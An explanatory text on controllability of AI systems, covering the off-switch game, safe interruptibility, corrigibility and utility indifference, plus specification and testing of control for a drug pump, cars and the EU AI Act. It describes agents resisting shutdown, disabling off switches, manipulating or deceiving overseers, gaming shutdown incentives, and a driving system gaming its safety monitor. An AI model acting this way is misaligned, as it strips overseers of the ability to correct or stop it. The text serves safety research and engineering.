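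Suppose the action is booking a particular hall. The robot believes the booking is worth +10 to the organiser with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, because the hall may not suit some of her guests. A perfect human knows which value is correct and decides accordingly.

| Robot's choice | Good hall (0.8) | Bad hall (0.2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book immediately | +10 | −20 | 4 |
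| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than booking immediately, because the organiser stops the booking exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human decides perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

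Real people make mistakes. Suppose the organiser makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the hall is good or bad. The value of waiting is then

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This exceeds 4 only if e is less than one third. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, and the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an automated car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch.

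The limit also depends on how sure the robot is. If it is 99% certain that the hall is good, booking immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should wait only if the organiser errs in fewer than about 2% of cases. If it is completely certain, any chance that she errs is a reason to bypass her. This makes an overconfident robot dangerous, because it has little reason to accept the correction it needs.

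The value of waiting also depends on which kind of error the human makes. Let f be the share of good bookings that the organiser needlessly stops, and m the share of bad ones that she lets through. Waiting is then worth 8 − 8f − 4m. A person who approves everything (f = 0, m = 1) leaves the robot with 4, the same as if it had acted alone. The coding testers who missed about 86% of the planted commands would still make waiting slightly worthwhile, provided they needlessly stopped almost nothing and the delay itself lost no value. In this model, careless approval makes the switch nearly useless, but only frequent needless stops give the robot a reason to disable it.

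Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't use a constant error rate. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and set the probability that the human allows an action of value U at

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the organiser would wrongly stop 27% of the good bookings and allow 12% of the bad ones, and waiting would be worth about 5.4. The model favours human control by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, but people who are tired or in a hurry can make mistakes then too.

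The game doesn't show how to build agents. One difficulty is that a robot can be too uncertain. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), such a robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty is a necessary condition for the robot to leave its switch alone. It may not be sufficient, as the organiser with a 40% error rate illustrates.

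In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. If programmers build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them, the agent may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty covers only the facts, not the mistaken formula it uses to evaluate them. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's benefit and that the robot treats her decision as evidence of what benefits her. The game does not address whether anyone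 can build a system that meets both assumptions.

### Learning without learning to avoid the button

Some agents keep learning while they work, and interruptions can distort what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time the robot needs to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important. A robot with more options might learn to disable its off switch.

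Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions don't permanently distort its learning. In the long run, it should choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's rule for choosing actions, not as an event in its surroundings.

Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two common methods of reinforcement learning both keep a table Q with the estimated value of each action a in each state s. After an action, they adjust the estimate towards a target that consists of the reward r and the value of what comes next, in the new state s′, reduced by a factor γ below 1:

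Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all possible next actions a′)  
Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action a′ that the agent actually takes

When an operator forces the robot to stand still in the rain, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate of the value of going outside, so the estimate falls. Q-learning uses the best available next action in its estimate, regardless of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A programmer can fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its formula with one the agent would have chosen itself.

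The proofs require the probability that a button press works to start below 1 and approach 1 over time, because a robot that is always interrupted at the same place may never explore what lies beyond it. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient for Q-learning, a press at step t fails with probability c/log(t), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. That failure rate would be unacceptable in an emergency stop, so a real robot would need a separate switch that always works, and every use of that switch would weaken the guarantee.

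The proofs for Q-learning and repaired Sarsa also require that the robot can get from every state to every other. This isn't true of a robot that can fall down a lift shaft and not get back out. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the rewards correctly, and they leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible.

Another weakness of an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it is that it doesn't prepare for interruptions. For example, a robot that staff switch off every night at two should put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong expect that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

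### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, a higher standard than tolerating a shutdown button. Such an agent must at least tolerate being altered or switched off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it creates other agents.

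One small test case is to give an agent a goal that makes it shut down when somebody presses a button but otherwise leaves its work unchanged. Rewarding the agent for shutting down gives it a reason to interfere with the button unless the reward exactly matches what it expects to earn by continuing. Suppose it expects 10 points from continuing. If shutting down earns 3, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting somebody to press it, if necessary by doing something alarming. The reward would have to be exactly 10, and it would have to change whenever the agent's expected points from continuing changed.

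*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, adjusts the number automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary shutdown reward plus a correction:

correction = expected value of working if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total in both cases. It won't give up any of its work to make a press more or less likely, and it shuts down when the press comes.

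But the correction also compensates the agent for damage it should avoid. Suppose the conference agent is about to create the catering agent, and adding a stop function would reduce the value of its own work from 10 to 9.99. Without the stop function, a shutdown would leave the catering agent ordering food for a cancelled event, and the shutdown reward would be very low, but the correction would rise by exactly enough to offset this. The conference agent therefore expects 10 without the stop function and 9.99 with it, so it leaves the function out, however much damage the catering agent could do.

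The correction has another fault, which a coin toss can illustrate. An agent gets 10 points for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin shows tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected value when nobody presses it rises to 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so the agent expects 10 in either case and builds the arm. In a more serious setting, an agent without access to its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment so that people would switch it off.

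Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They consider the problem with newly created agents harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. They also find penalties for deception inadequate, because an agent that benefits from deceiving its programmers still has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. In 2015, they concluded that no known solution met all their requirements.

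*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Such an agent might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but the paper considers this a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explicitly models blocking and causing a shutdown as actions an agent can take. It requires the agent to do neither and still pursue its objectives effectively while it is running.

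How much this matters for present-day agents depends on what they can access. If the conference agent has no access to the server that manages its credentials, the charity can revoke them whatever the agent's incentives are. Soares and colleagues note that a simple agent is easy to switch off, and that the problem begins when an agent can consider ways to prevent shutdown. Language models also do not necessarily maximise a fixed goal, unlike the agents in these proofs.

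Soares and colleagues nevertheless consider it unwise to build a system with an incentive to resist and rely only on barriers to control it, because a sufficiently capable agent might find a way around them. Barriers do fail, as they did when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the proofs also show that the incentives are hard to get right, so developers have good reason to enforce external controls as well.

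### When the activity spreads

Suppose thousands of organisations use such agents, and the agents place orders with one another. The charity's agent reserves a hall from the venue's agent, which hires chairs through a supplier's agent, which books a lorry. The charity can stop its own agent within a second, but the lorry will still arrive because stopping that agent doesn't cancel the bookings the others have made.

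*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) acknowledges that switching a system off works well when it runs on known infrastructure. But relying on a simple off switch assumes that people recognise the danger in time, that they can reach the components causing it, and that the interruption doesn't create a greater hazard. Each assumption can fail when an activity runs through several organisations. Suppose a charity's AI agent orders chairs the charity doesn't need from a supplier's agent. The supplier's staff see an ordinary order and have no reason to question it, and nobody at the charity has the authority to stop the delivery lorry. If a hospital gets its linen through the same supplier's agent, shutting that agent down may do more harm than delivering the chairs.

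Dependence on an agent can weaken control over it even when every switch works. If the supplier has dismissed the staff who used to take orders by telephone, its managers will hesitate to stop the agent, and the longer they rely on it, the fewer people will know how to manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and practised procedures for the transition. They also list the ability to observe an activity, trace its source and isolate its parts, but offer no way to measure all of these together. They don't regard distributed activity as inherently uncontrollable.

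These problems need different remedies. The supplier could attach the original customer's name to every order so that a cancellation can follow it down the chain. The venue could allow an hour before a booking becomes binding, and the bank could hold large deposits for a day. Each company also needs someone who answers the phone and has the authority to cancel. Control over activity this widespread is therefore a property of the whole social and technical system, including its contracts, staff and fallback arrangements, not of any single agent.

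## How can the required degree of control be specified and tested?

A testable requirement specifies who may intervene, on what signal, at which control points, within what time, reaching which safe state, with what side effects, and what happens if nobody responds. For example, a promise in the supplier's contract that "a human can cancel any order" would be untestable, because it doesn't specify who may cancel, how that person learns that an order is wrong, or whether a cancellation still counts after the lorry has left.

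### A specification for the drug pump

The manufacturer of the conditionally automated noradrenaline pump might answer the seven questions as follows. The figures are illustrations, not medical guidance.

| Question | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who may intervene? | Anyone on the ward staff may freeze the dose. Only nurses and doctors with a valid badge may change it. | People with and without a badge try both. |
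| On what signal? | The pump sounds an alarm and pages the nurse if the pressure reading fails or stays outside 55 to 80 mmHg for 60 seconds. | Testers unplug the sensor and feed in readings just inside and outside the limits. |
| At which control points? | A "hold" button freezes the dose and a dial sets it by hand. Neither depends on the dosing software. | Testers crash the software, then use both. |
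| Within what time? | "Hold" works within 1 second. A nurse has set the dose by hand within 5 minutes of the fault. | Testers time unannounced drills by day and by night. |
| Reaching which safe state? | The pump delivers a constant dose chosen by a nurse, and the pressure stays between 60 and 75 mmHg for 5 minutes. | Nurses treat a simulated patient. |
| With what side effects? | The changeover interrupts the flow for at most 5 seconds and causes no surge. | A scale weighs the fluid as it leaves the tube. |
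| What if nobody responds? | The pump keeps the last reliable dose and pages a second nurse after 30 seconds. It does not switch itself off. | The first nurse deliberately ignores her pager. |

The time limit has to be achievable for the ward staff as well as safe for the patient. If the alarm sounds 60 seconds after the fault, and the nurse needs 120 seconds to reach the bed and another 60 to set the dose, she finishes 240 seconds after the fault. A second nurse who sets out 30 seconds after the first finishes at 270 seconds, still within the 300-second limit. If the pump waited 90 seconds after the alarm before paging her, she would finish at 330 seconds, 30 seconds too late.

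The manufacturer must also decide whether the first nurse can stop the second call by tapping "seen" on her pager. If she can and is then held up, nobody is on the way to the patient. Otherwise, two nurses come to nearly every alarm. For a drug this dangerous, an unnecessary trip is probably better than a delayed response, as long as false alarms are rare.

The definition of the safe state affects when testers may stop timing. ISO/IEC divide a change of state into *launching*, in which the system carries out its internal operations, and *adaptation*, an unstable period that can follow while the system and its surroundings adjust to each other. The pump's motor changes speed almost immediately, but the patient's blood pressure takes minutes to settle, so a test that ends when the motor changes speed covers only launching. ISO/IEC call a state stable to the degree that its parameters remain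 unchanged over a specified period, within a tolerance that depends on the purpose. In the pump's specification, the tolerance is 60 to 75 mmHg and the period is 5 minutes.

### What changes at higher levels of automation

At high automation, nobody has to be on standby while the patient is stable, so the last question becomes the most important. The pump has to reach a safe state without a nurse, so the time limit no longer includes the nurse's walk to the bed. That state also has to remain safe until somebody comes. Holding the last dose may be safe for five minutes but not for two hours, because the patient's condition changes. A highly automated pump therefore needs a second pressure sensor or another way to keep adjusting the dose after the first sensor fails.

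A fully automated pump also starts and ends the treatment, so it needs new control points. The doctor needs a way to prevent a start and to continue a treatment that the pump is about to end. If the pump could also change its own target pressure, which would make it autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense, the specification would have to state who may veto a new target and whether the old one applies while that decision is pending.

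The "hold" button, the dial and the limits on side effects can stay the same at every level. A nurse will badly need the dial if the automation on a fully automated pump fails, though the manufacturer may be tempted to remove it because nobody is expected to use it.

### What TS 8200 offers

TS 8200 provides a general framework for such a specification. Clause 7 contains general requirements for controllability, separate requirements for systems that continue to learn, and controllability levels. Clause 8 gives guidance for the inception, design and development stages, and its design guidance covers the choice of approach, the architecture, training data, risk management and safety-critical systems. Clause 9 covers verification and validation, and two annexes give examples of how to document the results. Because TS 8200 applies to all kinds of AI systems, the people who know the pump and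 its patients have to supply the figures.

ISO/IEC want designers, developers, managers and users to help identify the attributes of the intended target states. This matters for the pump because an engineer might choose "motor off" as the safe state, but an intensive-care nurse would object.

Engineers generally use *verification* to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether it meets its users' needs. The pump could pass verification but fail validation. Its blood pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If somebody raises the bed and leaves the sensor 20 centimetres too low, the weight of the fluid in the line adds about 15 mmHg to the reading. The pump then keeps the displayed pressure at 65 while the true pressure is 50. No alarm sounds, and the pump still meets every requirement in the table, so the specification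 is inadequate. The manufacturer could improve it by requiring the pump to compare its reading with one from a cuff on the patient's arm.

Clause 9 distinguishes functional from non-functional testing. In general, a *functional test* of the pump checks whether pressing "hold" freezes the dose, while a *non-functional test* checks how well this works, for example how quickly the dose freezes or whether it still freezes when the battery is nearly empty. A useful non-functional test would cut the sensor signals to ten pumps on the same ward at once, because three nurses can't reach ten beds within the time limit even if every alarm works perfectly.

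Clause 9 also provides for *retrospective validation*, which usually means judging a system already in use by its records. A hospital could examine a year of alarms and calculate how often a nurse set the dose in time. These records are more realistic than a drill because they come from real shifts. But they don't include alarms that should have sounded and didn't, so the hospital would also have to search patients' charts for unexplained falls in blood pressure.

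ISO and IEC are developing more detailed guidance on testing. Their *Overview of testing AI systems* recommends choosing tests according to the risks and adds AI-specific ones, such as tests of data quality. Their *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO's catalogue dated that document's first edition October 2025 and listed it as under publication.

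### How good is the evidence for a control?

A manufacturer can truthfully claim that a pump "has a hold button" without knowing whether it works. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore grades the evidence for a control on four cumulative levels:

- L0, present: the control exists and somebody has recorded it.
- L1, designed: reviewers have confirmed that the control operates outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way around it, and that it fails safely.
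- L2, observed: measurements under stated, challenging conditions meet thresholds that the testers fixed in advance.
- L3, verified: an independent party has checked the measurements.

A control that misses its threshold stays at L1, and a control tested by its own team can't get beyond L2. Where failure would have serious consequences, *R-BED* requires at least L2 and expects L3. Knight Capital's $2 million trading limit would have been at L0 on this scale, because it wasn't connected to the orders.

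The rule about thresholds prevents manufacturers from fitting the threshold to the result, a common form of self-deception. For example, a manufacturer that measures first and finds that nurses take up to seven minutes may be tempted to declare seven minutes acceptable. *R-BED* also requires testers to use the cautious end of the statistical uncertainty range, which is the lower bound for a success rate and the upper bound for a failure rate. The distance between this bound and the measured rate depends mainly on the number of trials.

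### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers press "hold" n times and it works every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of such a perfect series is pⁿ. To demonstrate a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence, they need enough trials that a pump with a lower rate would pass less than 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

For p = 0.99 this gives 298.07, so they need 299 trials. If one trial fails, they need more trials to support the same claim:

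| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Passing 299 trials without a failure does not show that the button always works, because a button that fails once in 100 presses still has about a 5% chance of passing. The test can also reject good equipment. A button that works 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance of passing, so the manufacturer would be wise to plan for a larger test that allows one failure.

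The number of failures allowed must be set before the test. A manufacturer that discards every failed series and starts again could eventually get a bad button to pass. If the button's true success rate is exactly 99%, ten complete series have about a 40% chance of including at least one with no failures. Starting again is legitimate after a real repair, but the report should then include the earlier failures.

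The calculation also requires independent trials that represent real use. Pressing the button of one pump 299 times in an afternoon reveals little about the other pumps from the factory, or about the same pump after three years of cleaning with disinfectant. Ten nurses who each respond to 30 alarms don't provide 300 independent trials, because a nurse who misunderstands the display may make the same mistake every time. The testers need 299 different nurses to demonstrate that 99% of nurses can take over.

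### Controllability classes for cars

The car industry has long used such percentages. ISO 26262 sorts hazardous events into four classes of controllability, which depend on how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm:

| Class | Name | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
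| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90%, but less than 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine this controllability class (C) with the severity of the possible injuries (S) and the driver's exposure to the situation (E) to obtain an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL, from A to D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the highest classes, S3, E4 and C3, add up to 10 and give the strictest level, ASIL D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A fault with S3 and E4 is therefore ASIL B if almost every driver can control it and ASIL D if many can't, so the controllability class greatly affects how much work the manufacturer has to do.

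The percentages appear in an informative annex to the standard. *Estimation of Controllability Based on Driver Behavior* (2014) criticizes ISO 26262 for describing no specific method for assigning a controllability class. In an experiment with weak brake assistance, it counted the drivers who reduced the outcome by at least one severity class compared with not reacting. This criterion is more generous than avoiding harm, since it would include a driver who broke an arm in a crash that would otherwise have been fatal.

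Another approach is to ask experts. Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2015), in *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders*, had experienced riders judge faults on real motorcycles. The riders gave similar ratings for sudden unintended acceleration, ranging from C0 to C3 depending on its strength. They rated unintended braking in a bend C0 at every strength tested. Experts can try faults that would be too dangerous for ordinary riders, but their agreement doesn't show that a beginner would cope equally well.

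An industry code of practice accepts 20 valid runs with ordinary drivers as the minimum for demonstrating C2. If all 20 succeed, the lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence is about 86%, slightly below the 90% in the definition. The minimum was evidently chosen more for feasibility than for an exact match with the definition.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW road test in which 20 people drove on highways around Phoenix, Arizona, with their hands off the wheel. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and once without. All 20 drivers controlled both drifts. In the 18 cases with usable video, they reacted in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and faster with the warning.

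The 40 drifts aren't independent trials, because each driver experienced two. For each type of drift, 20 successes out of 20 support a success rate of about 86%, well below the 99% needed for C1. The result also depends on the definition of success. Several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car afterwards. Witt and colleagues counted these drifts as controllable because nobody crashed or lost control. A stricter criterion, such as keeping all four wheels in the lane, would have produced failures.

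The safety driver triggered the drifts only when the participant was attentive and there was little traffic. This was a sensible precaution on a public road, but it excluded the people most likely to react late. In interviews afterwards, 8 of 18 participants said they believed that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving, but they had still reacted promptly. A longer study would be needed to find out whether they would do so after six months of uneventful journeys.

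### Driverless vehicles and their fallbacks

Controllability can't be tested by measuring a driver's reactions if the car has no driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects controllability to rise generally to C3 from automation level 3 upwards, for example because the person in the car may be blind or have no driving licence. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) likewise expects some systems to move to higher ASILs as drivers become less available. This change is expensive for suppliers because, according to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), manufacturers of parts that contribute nothing to automated driving face stricter requirements when those parts go into automated vehicles, even though they work and fail exactly as before.

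Shinde and colleagues proposed an additional measure in June 2026. *Transferability* is a vehicle's ability to pass control from its main driving function to a fallback and reach a safe state or a condition of minimal risk without creating new hazards. The vehicle must do this within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the possible harm. The measure has four classes. A T0 vehicle has a fully redundant system and continues without interruption. A T1 vehicle usually reaches the hard shoulder or another safe place, a T2 vehicle may only manage to stop in its lane, and a T3 vehicle has no adequate fallback.

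Every claim about such a class must state the conditions: the operating environment, the type of fault, the situation on the road, the planned manoeuvre and the deadline. It must also give the results: the time until the vehicle detected the fault, until the fallback started and until the vehicle reached minimal risk, where it stopped, and the success rate with its confidence interval. The class depends on the lower bound of that interval. A claim that a robotaxi "pulls over safely 99% of the time" would be incomplete evidence, because it could refer only to dry roads with an empty hard shoulder.

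Shinde and colleagues compare the capability that designers claim with the one that tests support:

ΔT = T_achievable − T_designed

Suppose a robotaxi has a second computer that can drive it to the hard shoulder if the first one fails, so its design supports T1. In roadworks without a hard shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the company has to qualify its claim, test further or exclude such roadworks from the taxi's domain. At a gap of 2 or more, the claim is invalid unless the company changes the design or the domain. A positive gap is normal at the start of testing, according to Shinde and colleagues, but the company must show it in the safety documents and not average it away.

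This precision requires many tests. A company that distinguishes five environments and four types of fault has 20 combinations, and to demonstrate 99% in each it needs 20 × 299 = 5,980 trials without a failure. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that a finite series of fault tests can't support arbitrarily high claims and that the best classes will require other methods, such as accelerated tests and statistical estimates of rare events.

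Their second measure, *predictability*, concerns people outside the vehicle. A pedestrian who has to decide within 4 seconds whether to cross, and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, must be able to tell within 2.5 seconds whether the car will yield. A monitor checks whether the car moves as people would expect in the situation, how clear its next move is, whether its signals match its movement, and whether it brakes or swerves without a visible reason. The worst result determines the class, from P0 to P3.

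The two classes combine into a figure on the familiar scale from C0 to C3:

C_u = min(3, T + Δ_P)

Here Δ_P is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with perfect fallback (T0) that nobody can anticipate (P3) would receive C2, whereas taking the worse of the two classes would give it C3. The formula gives fallback more weight because engineers can test it under controlled conditions. This makes the measurement more trustworthy, but it does not show that confusing pedestrians is less dangerous. Shinde and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration and mention the stricter rule as an alternative. Their rating would supplement the official controllability class and must not be used to relax safety requirements elsewhere.

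The classes are proposals that still need to be calibrated. Their descriptions use words such as "consistently" and "usually" without percentages, and the right limits may differ between a lorry in roadworks and a taxi at a pedestrian crossing. Shinde and colleagues also warn against training a driving system to score well on the same monitor that later supplies the safety evidence. The system might learn to raise its score without becoming any less confusing to pedestrians, so the evidence has to come from an independent monitor.

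### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law contains a less precise specification. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. These abilities cover some of the seven questions better than others:

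| Question | What Article 14 provides | What the pump's manufacturer and the hospital must add |
|---|---|---|
| Who may intervene? | People to whom the hospital assigns oversight | Which staff, and how many patients each has |
| On what signal? | They can detect anomalies and interpret the output | Alarm limits and the information on the display |
| At which control points? | Ways to disregard or override the output, and a "stop" button or similar procedure | "Hold" and the dial |
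| Within what time? | No figure | 1 second for "hold", 5 minutes for a manual dose |
| Reaching which safe state? | The system comes to a halt in a safe state | A constant dose, with the motor still running |
| With what side effects? | A general aim of minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Limits on interruptions and surges |
| What if nobody responds? | Nothing specific | The last reliable dose and a second nurse |

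Two of the entries need careful interpretation when applied to the pump. A nurse can override the next dose, but she can't reverse one that is already in the patient's blood. A literal "stop" would endanger the patient, so the pump needs the "similar procedure" that the article allows. A lawyer would look for an answer to the last question in a separate article on robustness, which mentions backup and fail-safe plans.

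Article 14 is narrower than TS 8200 in that it requires oversight by natural persons. An automatic air detector counts as a controller under TS 8200 but doesn't replace the nurse under the AI Act. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, the article prescribes how providers design a system and applies even where a human makes the final decision.

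The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation. The later date would apply to a drug pump that needs outside certification as a medical device.

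The delay was partly because the supporting standards were late. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which connects the Act's requirements with technical checks, draws on existing ISO and IEC standards for bias, robustness, risk management and data quality. For human oversight, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency, in 2025, and ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 42105 as guidance. A European standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC TS 8200 provides no such presumption, although Canada's standards body has adopted it nationally.

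### States, events and versions that tests miss

Testers can't deliberately create a state that nobody has thought of, but they can look for one by pressing "hold" at random moments during simulated treatments. This method easily finds common states but seldom finds rare ones. If the pump spends one ten-thousandth of its time in a state in which the button doesn't work, 299 random presses have about a 3% chance of finding it. Testers can improve their chances by combining faults, such as a low battery during a software restart, but they still have to choose which faults to combine.

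Rare events cause a similar problem even when everyone knows about them. Testers would need almost 300,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 presses on average. Engineers therefore also analyse how each part of the button can fail, test the parts separately and install a second switch that works differently, although a spilled infusion could still disable both switches.

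A test result applies only to the version tested. If the manufacturer updates the dosing software, the earlier trials no longer show that the alarm sounds in time. The trials of the "hold" button remain much more useful if the button's circuit is separate and the update hasn't changed it. Keeping the controls simple and independent therefore also reduces the testing needed after each update.

Nobody could repeat 299 trials every night for a pump that continues to learn from its patients. The AI Act allows a provider to describe such changes in advance, and those that stay within the description do not require a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer could, for instance, let the software adjust how strongly it reacts to a fall in pressure, but fix the maximum dose and the alarm limits in a part that doesn't learn. Testers could then check the fixed limits once and try the adjustable part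 at its extremes. A dangerous setting may still lie between the extremes, so the hospital has to keep recording alarms, overrides and their outcomes as long as the pump is in use.
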